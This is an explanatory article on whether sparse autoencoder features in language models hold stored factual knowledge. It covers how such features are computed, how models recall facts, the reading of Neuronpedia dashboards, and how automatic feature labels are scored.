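# Do sparse autoencoder features correspond to stored factual knowledge, and how can this be checked?

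## What an SAE feature is, and what it would mean for it to hold a fact

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. At each word or word fragment, the language model computes a long vector of numbers, and the SAE rebuilds that vector from a few active units out of many thousands. Researchers call the units features, and many of them respond to something a person can name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list features with labels such as "Byzantine Empire", "Meningitis symptoms" and "Rabbit".

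SAEs became popular because a language model's own neurons are hard to interpret. Each neuron tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, and a single concept tends to involve many neurons, so inspecting neurons one at a time reveals little about what the model represents. An SAE provides a different set of units, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept.

Some SAE features respond to a particular landmark, city or country. Some of these may be where the model stores facts about the place, such as the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Others may only indicate that the text has just mentioned the place. Telling the two apart requires some understanding of how a language model completes a sentence.

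### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model divides text into fragments called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A common word is usually one token, but a rarer name may be several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, a name split into four tokens: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

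Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The model first turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, that vector has 768 entries. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two contributions to the vector at every position. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the rule is

x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where ℓ is the number of the layer. The running total x is the residual stream. A layer can only add to it, though what it adds may cancel something that an earlier layer wrote.

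Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, transforms the vectors at those positions, and adds their weighted sum to the residual stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as a pair of vectors: one detects a pattern in the residual stream, and the other writes an output back to it. Many researchers therefore treat MLPs as a kind of memory, in which a pattern such as "Eiffel Tower" causes the MLP to write associated information to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position ("of") into probabilities for the next token, and "Paris" should be near the top.

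Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector at "Tower" is therefore the same whether the prompt continues with "is in the city of" or "was completed in the year". Anything the model computes about the tower at that position cannot depend on which fact is needed later.

The matrices inside the attention heads and MLPs are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. Activations, which include the residual stream, exist only while the model processes a particular text. If a model can complete a factual sentence when the prompt gives no hint of the answer, the information must have come from the weights. An SAE, however, takes only activations as input.

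### The arithmetic of a sparse autoencoder

Let x now be the residual-stream vector at one token, after one chosen layer. The SAE computes

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

x = x̂ + error

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix W_enc is the encoder direction of one feature. The SAE multiplies x by that row, adds a bias, and applies σ, a function that sets most of the results to zero. This gives the list a of feature activations. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a fixed bias. Suppose feature 5,021 has activation 12 at "Tower" and 0 at "is". Then the reconstruction at "Tower" contains 12 times column 5,021, and the one at "is" contains none of it.

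The list a is much longer than x. A widely used SAE for GPT-2 small expands 768 dimensions to 24,576 features, a factor of 32. One for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, expands 2,304 dimensions to 16,384 features, a factor of about seven. The longer list is still readable because nearly all of its entries are zero at any one token.

Training pushes in two directions at once. The usual loss is

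L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(a)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, S(a), penalises feature activation. In some SAEs it is the sum of the activations, and in others it is the number of activations that are not zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and usually a worse reconstruction.

The choice of σ varies, and different families of SAE can arrive at different features:

- ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.
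- TopK keeps the K largest values and zeroes the rest, so it needs no separate penalty.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, and returns zero below the threshold and the unchanged value above it.

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active units and has no term for facts or concepts. If "Eiffel Tower" turns up often enough in the training text, a dedicated unit may help the SAE reconstruct the vectors that go with it. A unit for Parisian landmarks or one for tall iron structures might help too, and an SAE could learn all three. Peng and colleagues distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a quality that one can describe in words. They call a feature interpretable when its values track whether a single concept is present. Somebody has to propose that concept after training, so the label "Eiffel Tower" is a hypothesis about the feature,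 usually one that a language model wrote after seeing a sample of texts.

The SAE is not part of the language model. The model never computes a, and its later layers receive x, including the error. Saying that the model "uses" a feature is shorthand for saying that the part of x along the feature's direction affects later computation. If the vector at "Tower" contains information about Paris, that information may not be in the feature whose label looks relevant. It could be spread over thirty other active features, or be in the error, where no feature represents it.

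### How models seem to recall a fact

The idea that a landmark feature might hold facts comes largely from an account of factual recall developed in 2023. Geva and colleagues studied two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, on about 1,200 statements each. They kept only statements that the model completed correctly, so the account covers only successful recall.

They first looked for the layers where information reaches the final position. They blocked that position from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a window of neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking attention to the subject (here, "The Eiffel Tower") in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation ("is in the city of"), lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the effect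 appearing at earlier layers. The final position apparently takes in information about the relation before information about the subject.

To see what information is available at the subject, Geva and colleagues projected the vector at the last subject token onto the model's vocabulary, took the fifty highest-scoring tokens, and measured what share also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. That share rose through the layers to almost half. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position reduced the share by about 88 percent, while zeroing attention instead reduced it by less than 30 percent. The projection is only an approximation, and a rougher one in early layers, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

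Attention layers mostly carry out the last step. In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention layer added a vector to the final position whose top-scoring token was the eventual answer, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. When attention layers did this, the answer ranked on average about 1,000th in the subject's own vector, so they were doing more than copying whatever was most prominent there.

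On this account, early attention layers in the running prompt gather the pieces of the name onto its last token. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) includes this preliminary step in its summary of the standard picture. Early MLPs then add many of the tower's attributes, such as Paris, France, iron and Gustave, to the vector at "Tower". Later, the vector at "of", which by then reflects that a city should come next, draws Paris out of the vector at "Tower". If this is right, much of what the model can recall about the tower passes through a single residual-stream vector, at the last token of the name and somewhere before the upper layers, so that is the obvious place to put an SAE.

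Geva and colleagues also found attention heads whose own weights mapped the subject to the attribute, which complicates this picture slightly. They found such a head in 30.2 percent of the cases in which attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and in 39.3 percent of those cases in GPT-J. In such a case, the vector at "Tower" might only need to identify the tower, and the head could supply "Paris" by itself.

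The outline has held up in other models. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B and 9B for basketball players, films, songs and cities. Early attention heads merge the name into its last token, and later heads move attributes to the end of the prompt. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a comparable transfer in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The relevant information stays at the subject for most of the network and moves to the masked position at around layers 25 to 28.

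The role of the early MLPs is less uniform. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed this role in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention contributed more in Qwen models. Their DeepSeek model behaved like Qwen, as expected, since it was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. The Qwen result also depended on the method. Restoring clean activations pointed to early attention, but feeding corrupted activations into the same attention layers hardly reduced the effect. Choe and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the second method not suppressing attention enough. A third method, which blocked the layers' output completely, also pointed to early attention.

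Yona and colleagues report a result that is hard to square with this, because it concerns early MLP neurons, though it is clearest in a Qwen model. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran varied prompts and looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the entity's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99 percent of the entities. They then replaced the name in a question with the placeholder "X", gave that position the vector of an average entity, and switched on the missing entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could normally answer, the correct answer was among its top five next tokens 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when they switched on another entity's neuron. The 63.3 percent is probably somewhat inflated, since they tuned the strength for each entity. They also multiplied neurons by a negative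 factor, and for 131 of the 200 entities the model lost access to facts about that entity while recall for others stayed near normal. They take this as a sign that recall needs the neuron, but a negative factor reverses the neuron's output instead of just removing it, so the loss shows how strongly the neuron can affect recall and not necessarily how much the model depends on it. The causal effects were weaker in the other six models.

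One way to fit these findings together is to think of the early neuron as an address that identifies the entity, with later layers still having to produce its attributes. Experiments by Hochman and colleagues on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B suggest that this takes several steps. They looked for the smallest set of layers that must process an entity's vector before the model can give a particular answer. They first found the earliest layer after which the vector needs no further processing, then fed activations from a decoy entity to as many of the remaining layers as they could while still getting the answer. In their worked example, "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with Bill Gates as the decoy, layers 4 and 8 are enough to get "German". Most facts needed more than one layer, and the layers were often not adjacent. Most facts could also be retrieved through at least one other set of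 layers, usually deeper and longer than the one the model normally relies on.

The answer also depends on the relation in the prompt, not only on the subject. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b, and found that the model adds together the contributions of several mechanisms. Some attention heads attend to the subject and extract facts about it whether or not the prompt asks for them. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, for example, one of these heads still promotes "basketball". Other heads attend to the relation and promote many countries, more or less regardless of the subject. A third group does both, and MLPs also promote answers in the right category. None of these mechanisms needs to be enough by itself, because their contributions overlap on the correct answer. So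 when a prompt asks for the Eiffel Tower's city, part of the model's preference for "Paris" over "iron" comes from the words "city of" rather than from the subject.

Some facts also change with time, and for these the entity's vector is less self-contained than the 2023 account implies. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right club depends on the year. In four models of seven to eight billion parameters, the year affected the answer by two routes. One changed the vector at the last token of the name so that it favoured the club for that year. The other went from the year to the final position without passing through the name. Both routes contributed in most queries. For a fact like who is mayor of Paris, unlike the location of the Eiffel Tower, an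 SAE at the last token of the entity's name would therefore capture only part of what determines the answer.

### Four claims about one feature

Suppose, then, that an SAE trained on a middle layer has a feature with the label "Eiffel Tower". A person who says that the feature "represents knowledge of the Eiffel Tower" might mean any of the following:

1. The feature fires when a text mentions the Eiffel Tower.
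2. The feature carries a particular fact about the tower, for instance that it stands in Paris.
3. The model uses the feature when it recalls that fact.
4. The model's weights store the fact at or near the layer from which the SAE takes its input.

It is easiest to establish that a feature fires on mentions of the Eiffel Tower. This requires running the model on a large and varied body of text and counting both kinds of error: mentions of the tower where the feature stays at zero, and activations where the text doesn't refer to the tower. Including other names, such as "la tour Eiffel", helps show whether the feature responds to the tower or to a string of letters. These tests require no intervention on the model. However, they don't involve the tower's location, so a feature could pass all of them in a model that had never learned that the tower is in Paris.

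In a weak sense, any feature that reliably fires on the Eiffel Tower carries the tower's location, because anyone who sees it fire can look the location up, but the location then comes from an outside source. A more useful test is whether the feature fires on different entities that share the attribute. If it fires on other Paris landmarks, such as the Louvre and Notre-Dame, including some that weren't used to find it, and doesn't fire on Big Ben, then it holds something about Paris and not only about one building. Features for Paris, France and French culture would still give similar results on most landmarks, so the test also needs cases that distinguish them, such as landmarks in Lyon.

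Earlier work cited by Hochman and colleagues gives some reason to expect attributes to appear as directions. For many relations, a roughly linear transformation of the vector at the entity's last token was enough to recover the attribute. This does not work for every relation, and *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier research had not identified what distinguishes the relations where it fails. So if a search finds no feature for an attribute, the model may still hold the fact in a form that a list of directions captures badly.

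Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, set a stricter standard for saying that features contain a fact. If a set of features contains the knowledge that Toronto is in Canada, then replacing their values with the ones they take for Tokyo should make the model place Toronto in Japan. A swap aimed only at the country should also leave the model's answer about the continent unchanged. Under this standard, a feature would not count if an observer could read the country from it but no later layer used it. A claim that features "contain" facts may refer to either standard, and the same feature can meet one and fail the other.

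The claim that a model uses a feature to recall a fact is causal, and only an intervention can support it. One can remove the feature's contribution at "Tower" and see whether "Paris" becomes less likely, or add the contribution to a prompt about another building and see whether "Paris" becomes more likely. Either result should be compared with the effects on other facts about the tower and on other landmarks, and with the effect of removing an unrelated feature of similar size. Without these comparisons, general damage to the model can look like the loss of one fact. The token and layer also matter, because a Paris feature that fires at the final "of" in a late layer may reflect the word the model is about to produce, after recall has already happened.

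Research on recall makes such results harder to interpret, whether or not removal has an effect. If it has none, the model may have switched to another set of layers of the kind that Hochman and colleagues found. If "Paris" becomes less probable but remains the top answer, the heads that respond to "city of" may be keeping it there. The order of the claims can also mislead, because the model can use a feature to recall a fact that the feature doesn't carry. A feature that only identifies the Eiffel Tower could be indispensable to recall, while a later attention head supplies the city from its own weights. Deleting that feature would then remove the location, height and architect together, whereas deleting a feature that carried only the location should leave the other two in place.

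Storage is the hardest of the four to show, and activations alone cannot show it. If a prompt says that an invented building, the Marlow Spire, is in Paris and then asks for its city, a Paris feature may fire at the name and help produce the answer, although the weights contain no such fact. Removing the sentence that gives the location is an easy control for this, but it doesn't show where a fact is stored. The residual stream accumulates information across layers, so what is visible at layer 12 may have entered at layer 3, or gradually over several layers in between. If an attention head in a later layer makes the link to Paris, the fact is stored after the SAE's layer. Evidence of storage has to come from the weights. It should show which matrices write the feature's direction when the model processes "Eiffel Tower", and whether changing those matrices alters the fact and leaves other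 facts alone. Even a successful change would not settle where the fact is stored because, as Geva and colleagues point out, researchers have managed to edit facts at layers other than those where tracing methods place them.

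## Reading a feature's activations

Anyone with a copy of the model and the SAE can check whether a feature fires on mentions of the Eiffel Tower by running text through the model, passing the residual-stream vectors to the encoder, and reading the feature's activations. The calculation is quick, but several choices affect what the results seem to show.

### Choosing the layer and the text

An SAE takes its input vectors from one place in the model, which interpretability software calls a hook point. Hook point names are easy to misread. Layers are numbered from zero, so "blocks.3.hook_resid_pre" means the residual stream just before layer 3, after three layers have added their output. "blocks.6.hook_resid_post" means the residual stream just after layer 6, when seven layers have added theirs. If an SAE receives vectors from the wrong hook point, it will still return activations, and they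 may look plausible.

The vectors also need to be prepared the same way as in training. Delisle and Tan (2026) note in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, unlike many others, centre and rescale each vector before encoding it.

The text should mention the entity in varied sentences and include other landmarks and plenty of ordinary prose. It also helps to keep passages about as long as those used in training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs reconstruct later positions less well, possibly because more features are present there, so the reconstruction error may include more of the vector in a long passage.

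### Leaving out the first token

In many models, the vector at the first position is much longer than the others, and this holds for almost any token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that 99.65 percent of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary produce such a vector when they come first, as do 98.40 percent of the tokens in Qwen 2.5 7B's. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that in GPT-2 small, vectors at the first position are more than ten times as long as the others, except in the early layers and the last one. The usual explanation is that attention heads attend to the first position when there is nothing to retrieve from the others.

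Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variation among a model's vectors lies along a single direction. In GPT-2, it was 96.66 percent with the first token included and 3.89 percent without it. Their own SAEs allow 64 active features per token. In GPT-2 and two other models, on tokens whose vectors spike along the dominant direction, about 63 of those 64 features were at least slightly aligned with it. The features active at the first token therefore mostly reflect the spike. If a feature's largest value comes from that token, its values everywhere else will look misleadingly small by comparison.

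Dropping the first token isn't enough in every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that it reduced the dominant direction's share only from 99.87 to 99.68 percent. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* explains that full stops and line breaks can produce similar spikes. One remedy is to discard any token whose vector is more than, say, ten times the median length. When Delisle and Tan tried this on Qwen3-8B, it removed about 0.8 percent of tokens at the early and middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the dominant direction comes mostly from the special marker that opens a text. Dropping position zero reduced the share from 76.52 to 66.73 percent, and dropping the special tokens as well reduced it to 14.87 percent, so it is safer to identify the marker by its token than by its position. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, ignores start, end and padding markers throughout,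 because some SAEs were trained without them.

The input should still include the start marker if the model expects one. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that leaving it out worsened the predictions of every Gemma model tested. GPT-2's tokenizer adds no marker by default, so the first token of "Paris is the capital of" is "Paris", and excluding that token removes the entity. Starting with a few other words, as in "The city of Paris is", avoids the problem.

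### Maximum and density

The next step is to record the feature's activation at every remaining token. An activation of 12 means little by itself, because features have no common scale. It is fairly weak for a feature that reaches 60 on its strongest token in a large sample, but close to the maximum for one that never exceeds 13. The maximum also depends on the sample, since a larger or more relevant one may contain a token that activates the feature more strongly.

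Density is the share of tokens on which the feature fires at all:

density = (tokens with activation above zero) / (all tokens)

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that most of the features it studied were active on less than 0.1 percent of tokens. In general web text, a feature for one monument should have a density, or share of tokens on which it is active, well below that. Its density will be higher in travel guides, so a density figure is only meaningful if the text collection is named. Density also counts a barely detectable activation the same as the maximum.

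### The tokens that a feature promotes

The decoder direction gives a second, cheaper kind of evidence. Let d be that direction and u_t the vector with which the model scores token t at the end of its computation. Leaving out normalisation, the feature's direct effect on the token is

score(t) = u_t · d

The feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also estimates which input tokens activate the feature by comparing each token's initial vector with the encoder direction.

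The list of promoted tokens shows what the feature would do if its contribution went directly to the end of the model, but at layer 3 of GPT-2 small, nine more layers process it first. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* points out that an active feature can also change what its position attends to, and how strongly later positions attend to it, without corresponding to any recognisable token. An Eiffel Tower feature may therefore help the model recall Paris even if "Paris" is missing from its list. "Paris" would also be an unlikely next word after "Tower" in ordinary text. If it does appear on the list, that is a reason to test the feature further.

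### Why the strongest examples mislead

Most people start with the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, and these nearly always make it look more specific than it is. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose strongest activations all concern the Space Shuttle. Some of its weaker activations still involve spacecraft, but it also fires on "shuttle" in a passage that isn't about space and on "enterprise" in the name of the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with a Space Shuttle. Another feature in the same paper fires most strongly on nuclear weapons and more weakly on international conflict in general.

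People are also good at finding patterns in short lists. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) studied individual neurons in BERT, an older language model. In one dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 suggested something about song titles, but the pattern disappeared in sentences from Wikipedia. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), annotators in the BERT study found a pattern in the top sentences for 80 percent of 25 neurons and 82 percent of 33 random directions, but in only 14 percent of random sets of sentences. The samples are small, and BERT neurons are not SAE features, but a convincing set of top examples evidently doesn't show that a direction represents anything in the model.

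A better method is to divide the range of activations, from zero to the maximum, into intervals and draw random examples from each. Stanford NLP's *Concept* is a dashboard that does this for "references to specific places and their characteristics". Its top examples include New York's financial district but also the opening of an answer about Python lists. The seven other intervals mix the Sahara's dunes with an arithmetic problem about boxes of crackers and code for converting temperatures.

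The examples from each interval then have to be weighted by the number of activations in it. Suppose an Eiffel Tower feature fires on 300 tokens. The 40 activations above half its maximum all refer to the tower, but only 26 of the 260 weaker ones do. Only 66 of the 300 activations, or 22 percent, therefore refer to the tower, although all the top examples do. If the strong activations average 45 and the weak ones 5, the tower accounts for about 62 percent of the total activation.

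Which of the two percentages matters more depends on what causes the weak activations. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined a feature that fires when the word "board" is about to recur in a repeated phrase. Many of its weaker activations looked like false positives. Some were loose cases of the same pattern that the paper's automatic test had missed. Others may come from interference. If a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, the concepts' directions overlap, and a feature will sometimes activate weakly on concepts whose directions overlap with its own. Most of the feature's total activation still came from genuine cases, and larger activations have a larger effect on the model's output. This is a fair argument for giving weak activations less weight when describing what a feature mainly does.

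Reading only a feature's top twenty examples is less convincing when the question is whether the feature holds a fact, because it misses weak activations. For example, an Eiffel Tower feature might fire at a tenth of its maximum on the Louvre and Notre-Dame but not on Big Ben. Those weak activations could be the first sign that the feature represents something about Paris, or they could be interference between similar landmarks.

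### Where in the sentence to look

GPT-2 splits "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into ten tokens: "The", "E", "iff", "el", "Tower", "is", "in", "the", "city", "of". A feature for the tower might have an activation of 12 at "Tower" and zero everywhere else. It is unlikely to fire reliably at "E", because the text so far doesn't determine that the word will be "Eiffel". It also doesn't have to fire at "of", because attention can retrieve the information from "Tower" later.

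If a researcher records only the activation at the prompt's final token, this feature looks inactive. Averaging over the prompt gives 1.2, which is easy to dismiss as noise. The useful record is the activation at each token, with the last token of the name marked. That token changes with the wording. In "la tour Eiffel" it is "el", so a feature that depends on the English word "Tower" will not activate there.

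The word at a position strongly influences the feature activations read there. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) compared vectors from 38,000 prompts with the vectors that single tokens produce alone. The vector at the end of a prompt closely resembled at least one single-token vector, and the vector for the prompt's own last token was often among the nearest. Much of an SAE's input at "Tower" would therefore be similar if the text were about the Tower of London.

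One way to measure a feature's dependence on particular tokens is to take the 30 tokens with the highest average activation and calculate their share of the feature's total activation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) did this for features that seemed to track reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30 and 78 percent of these features got more than half their activation from their top 30 tokens. An Eiffel Tower feature will score high in any case because the name has so few tokens. Paraphrases and translations are a more useful test for it.

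### Three public dashboards

Neuronpedia is a public website with a page, or dashboard, for each feature of many released SAEs. Its guide, *SAE Features*, calls a feature a "thing that the model knows", which is a stronger claim than a dashboard can support. It also explains that a language model writes the automatic labels from each feature's top activations, so if those examples are misleading, the label will be too.

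Two of the features below come from SAEs for GPT-2 small that Joseph Bloom released in February 2024, according to Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* listing. These SAEs were trained on 300 million tokens of web text, according to Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small SAEs*. The third feature comes from Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B.

| Feature | Automatic labels | Density | Most promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
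| 11651, GPT-2 small, before layer 3 | "references to famous landmarks, particularly the 'Eiffel Tower'"; "mentions of the Eiffel Tower" | 0.010% | Towers, Tower, tower, skysc |
| 9147, GPT-2 small, before layer 7 | "locations and landmarks"; "proper nouns, specifically names of places and entities" | 0.483% | County, Borough, Township, Hills |
| 7154, Gemma 2B, after layer 6 | "capital cities or locations and their associated details" | 0.702% | unwarran, impra, desir, squa |

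These columns don't include the feature's maximum or weak activations. Finding those requires the feature's activation values on actual text, which the site's test box gives for any passage a visitor pastes in.

The Eiffel Tower feature looks the most specific of the three. Neuronpedia lists a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens for it, or about 3.1 million tokens. If the density comes from that sample, the feature fired on roughly 300 tokens. The ten tokens it promotes most include several forms of "tower" and two pieces of "skyscraper", but not "Paris" or "France".

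A feature from an earlier point in the same model casts some doubt on the label. Feature 11060 takes its input before layer 0, before any attention has taken place, so the vector at "Tower" contains only the token and its position. The feature therefore cannot distinguish the Eiffel Tower from any other tower, although one of its labels on Neuronpedia is "mentions of towers, specifically associated with notable landmarks". Its density is 0.009 percent, almost the same as that of 11651. It also promotes "Tower", "tower" and "Towers", with a top score of 4.03, compared with 1.11 for 11651. Feature 11651 may therefore respond to the word "Tower" in general, with the Eiffel Tower prominent among its strongest examples. It may instead fire at "el", in which case promoting "Tower" would complete the name. The density and the promoted tokens fit both explanations, but checking the activation at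 each token would settle which is correct.

For the "locations and landmarks" feature, the promoted tokens are more informative than the label. The ten that Neuronpedia lists also include "Heights", "Peninsula", "Valley", "Avenue" and "residents". Most of these can follow the first part of a place name, as in "Orange County" or "Beverly Hills", and none is a typical word for a monument. The feature probably fires partway through place names and helps predict how they continue. It fires on about one token in 200, which is far too often for a feature that responds only to famous landmarks.

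The capital-cities feature is harder to interpret. It fires on about one token in 140, which is more often than capital cities appear in web text, though the "associated details" in its label could cover many other tokens. The other promoted tokens on Neuronpedia include "madonna" and "lamborghini". The token it suppresses most is the marker that opens a text, at −2.60, followed by one at only −0.70. None of these tokens has an obvious connection with capitals. Eleven of Gemma 2B's eighteen layers come after the feature, so it may act mainly through them. The label may also be wrong, and checking this requires a sample from the whole activation range.

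### When two labels disagree

Many features on Neuronpedia have labels from more than one language model, and a disagreement between them is an easy-to-spot sign that a label may be wrong. Feature 1668, also before layer 3 of GPT-2 small, has three labels: "references to the Eiffel Tower", "mentions of the letter 'E'", and one that combines the two, about the letter "E" at the start of "Eiffel". The tokens it promotes include "fficient", "nerg", "agle" and "tymology", which turn an initial "E" into "Efficient", "Energ", "Eagle" and "Etymology". The second label is therefore almost certainly better than the first, but a search for "Eiffel Tower" would still return this feature.

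The same check works on a feature before layer 11 whose Neuronpedia labels mention "geographical locations or names" and "influential figures". The feature promotes "Al", "AL", "Alb", "Alm" and "Algeria", so both labels probably describe words that happen to begin with "Al". Neuronpedia labels a feature before layer 8 both "numeric values in a specific range" and "specific proper nouns, particularly names and locations", and at least one of those labels must be badly wrong. The difference is subtler for a layer-2 feature that Neuronpedia describes both as "instances of the word 'tower'" and as "references to various types of towers".

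A single label can be wrong without any such warning. One feature from a different layer-8 SAE has only the label "references to famous landmarks, specifically the Eiffel Tower" on Neuronpedia. Its density is 0.248 percent, about 25 times that of 11651, and it promotes "flush", "Genius" and "Cruise", so it can't be responding mainly to the Eiffel Tower. Mislabelled features may be common in the GPT-2 set, since *Tokenized SAEs* found that many features in that set mostly track simple properties of the input.

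### How far a reading can go

Readings of this kind can establish the first of the four claims about a feature, that it fires on mentions of a place, as long as they cover the whole activation range and include a count of the mentions it misses. A label, a density and a list of promoted tokens can only make that claim more or less plausible.

Activations can also provide some evidence that a feature carries a particular fact. On Neuronpedia, a layer-2 feature in Gemma 2 2B labeled "references to the city of Paris" promotes "Paris", "Tokyo", "Berlin" and "London", along with "medal" and "medals". All four cities have hosted the Olympics, which may explain the medals. These words are consistent with a feature that responds to the city's name, but they don't show that it would fire on Paris landmarks in passages that never mention the city.

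Reading a feature's activations cannot test the other two claims, about use in recall and storage in the weights. The promoted tokens depend on some of the model's weights, but only those that score the next token, not those that write the feature's direction into the residual stream.

Entering a few phrases in the test box would considerably narrow down what feature 11651 represents. If it fires as strongly on "the Tower of London" as on "the Eiffel Tower", it is a feature for the word "Tower". If it doesn't fire on "the Tower of London" but does fire on "la tour Eiffel", it is much more likely to represent the monument. If it also fires on "the Louvre", even weakly, it is worth checking whether it carries information about Paris.

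## Testing a label against held-out text and outside records

A label such as "landmarks in Paris" implies where a feature should fire and where it should stay at zero. One test is to give the label to a language model and measure how well the model predicts where the feature fires in new text. Another is to take a list compiled for a different purpose, such as a gazetteer, and count how often the feature's activity matches the list. Most published scores come from the first test because it works for any label and takes little effort. The second requires a suitable list, which usually exists for places.

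### How a language model writes a label

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages on which a GPT-2 neuron was active and write a short description of what they had in common. Paulo and colleagues adapted this method to SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens through the language model and recorded where each feature fired. To label each feature, Llama 3.1 70B then read 40 passages of 32 tokens, with delimiters around the activating tokens and their activations listed after each passage. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

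A window of 32 tokens is enough for most features, but it leaves out earlier text. If a feature fires on "it" because the Eiffel Tower was mentioned two paragraphs before, the label will probably be about pronouns.

The choice of passages also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and good at ruling out passages where the feature was off, but missed many weaker activations. Labels based on the whole activation range covered more of these but were sometimes too broad to be useful. The same feature might therefore be labeled "the Eiffel Tower" or "famous places", depending on the passages chosen.

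Some features fire too rarely for this procedure. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 30 percent of features fired on at most 200 of the 10 million tokens, and half of those features never fired. A feature for a minor landmark could easily be among them, so the text should include many passages about that landmark.

A newer method labels features without using passages. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations and fine-tune the model's later layers to describe the feature in words. They report that this also works for features that weren't in the training set and for separately trained SAEs. The label is based on what the feature writes to the residual stream, which may differ from what makes the feature fire, so it needs the same tests as any other label.

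### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The usual scores measure how well a language model, the scorer, can predict a feature's behaviour from its label alone.

In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer reads a passage and guesses the feature's activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the guesses and the true activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 if they are unrelated. The test passages usually include a large share of the feature's strongest examples, which favours labels that describe only those examples.

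In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 100 non-activating ones. In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

These scores can differ for the same label. Suppose a feature fires at "Tower" only in passages about the Eiffel Tower, but its label is "the word 'Tower'". The label will score well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but it should score worse on detection because a scorer using it will also pick passages about the Tower of London. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason. When they asked people to rate 81 labels, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation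 and 0.59 with detection. Detection and fuzzing also cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

Labels are typically informative but not very reliable. EleutherAI, the research group that released this labelling software, reports a balanced accuracy of 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For less active features, accuracy could fall below 40 percent. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports similar medians, 75 percent for detection and 76 percent for fuzzing, and finds that more specific features tend to score higher. Two labels from Paulo and colleagues fit this pattern. One, for third-person feminine pronouns and nouns for women, scores 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, for nouns that refer to "people, places, ideas, or concepts", scores 0.68 and 0.56.

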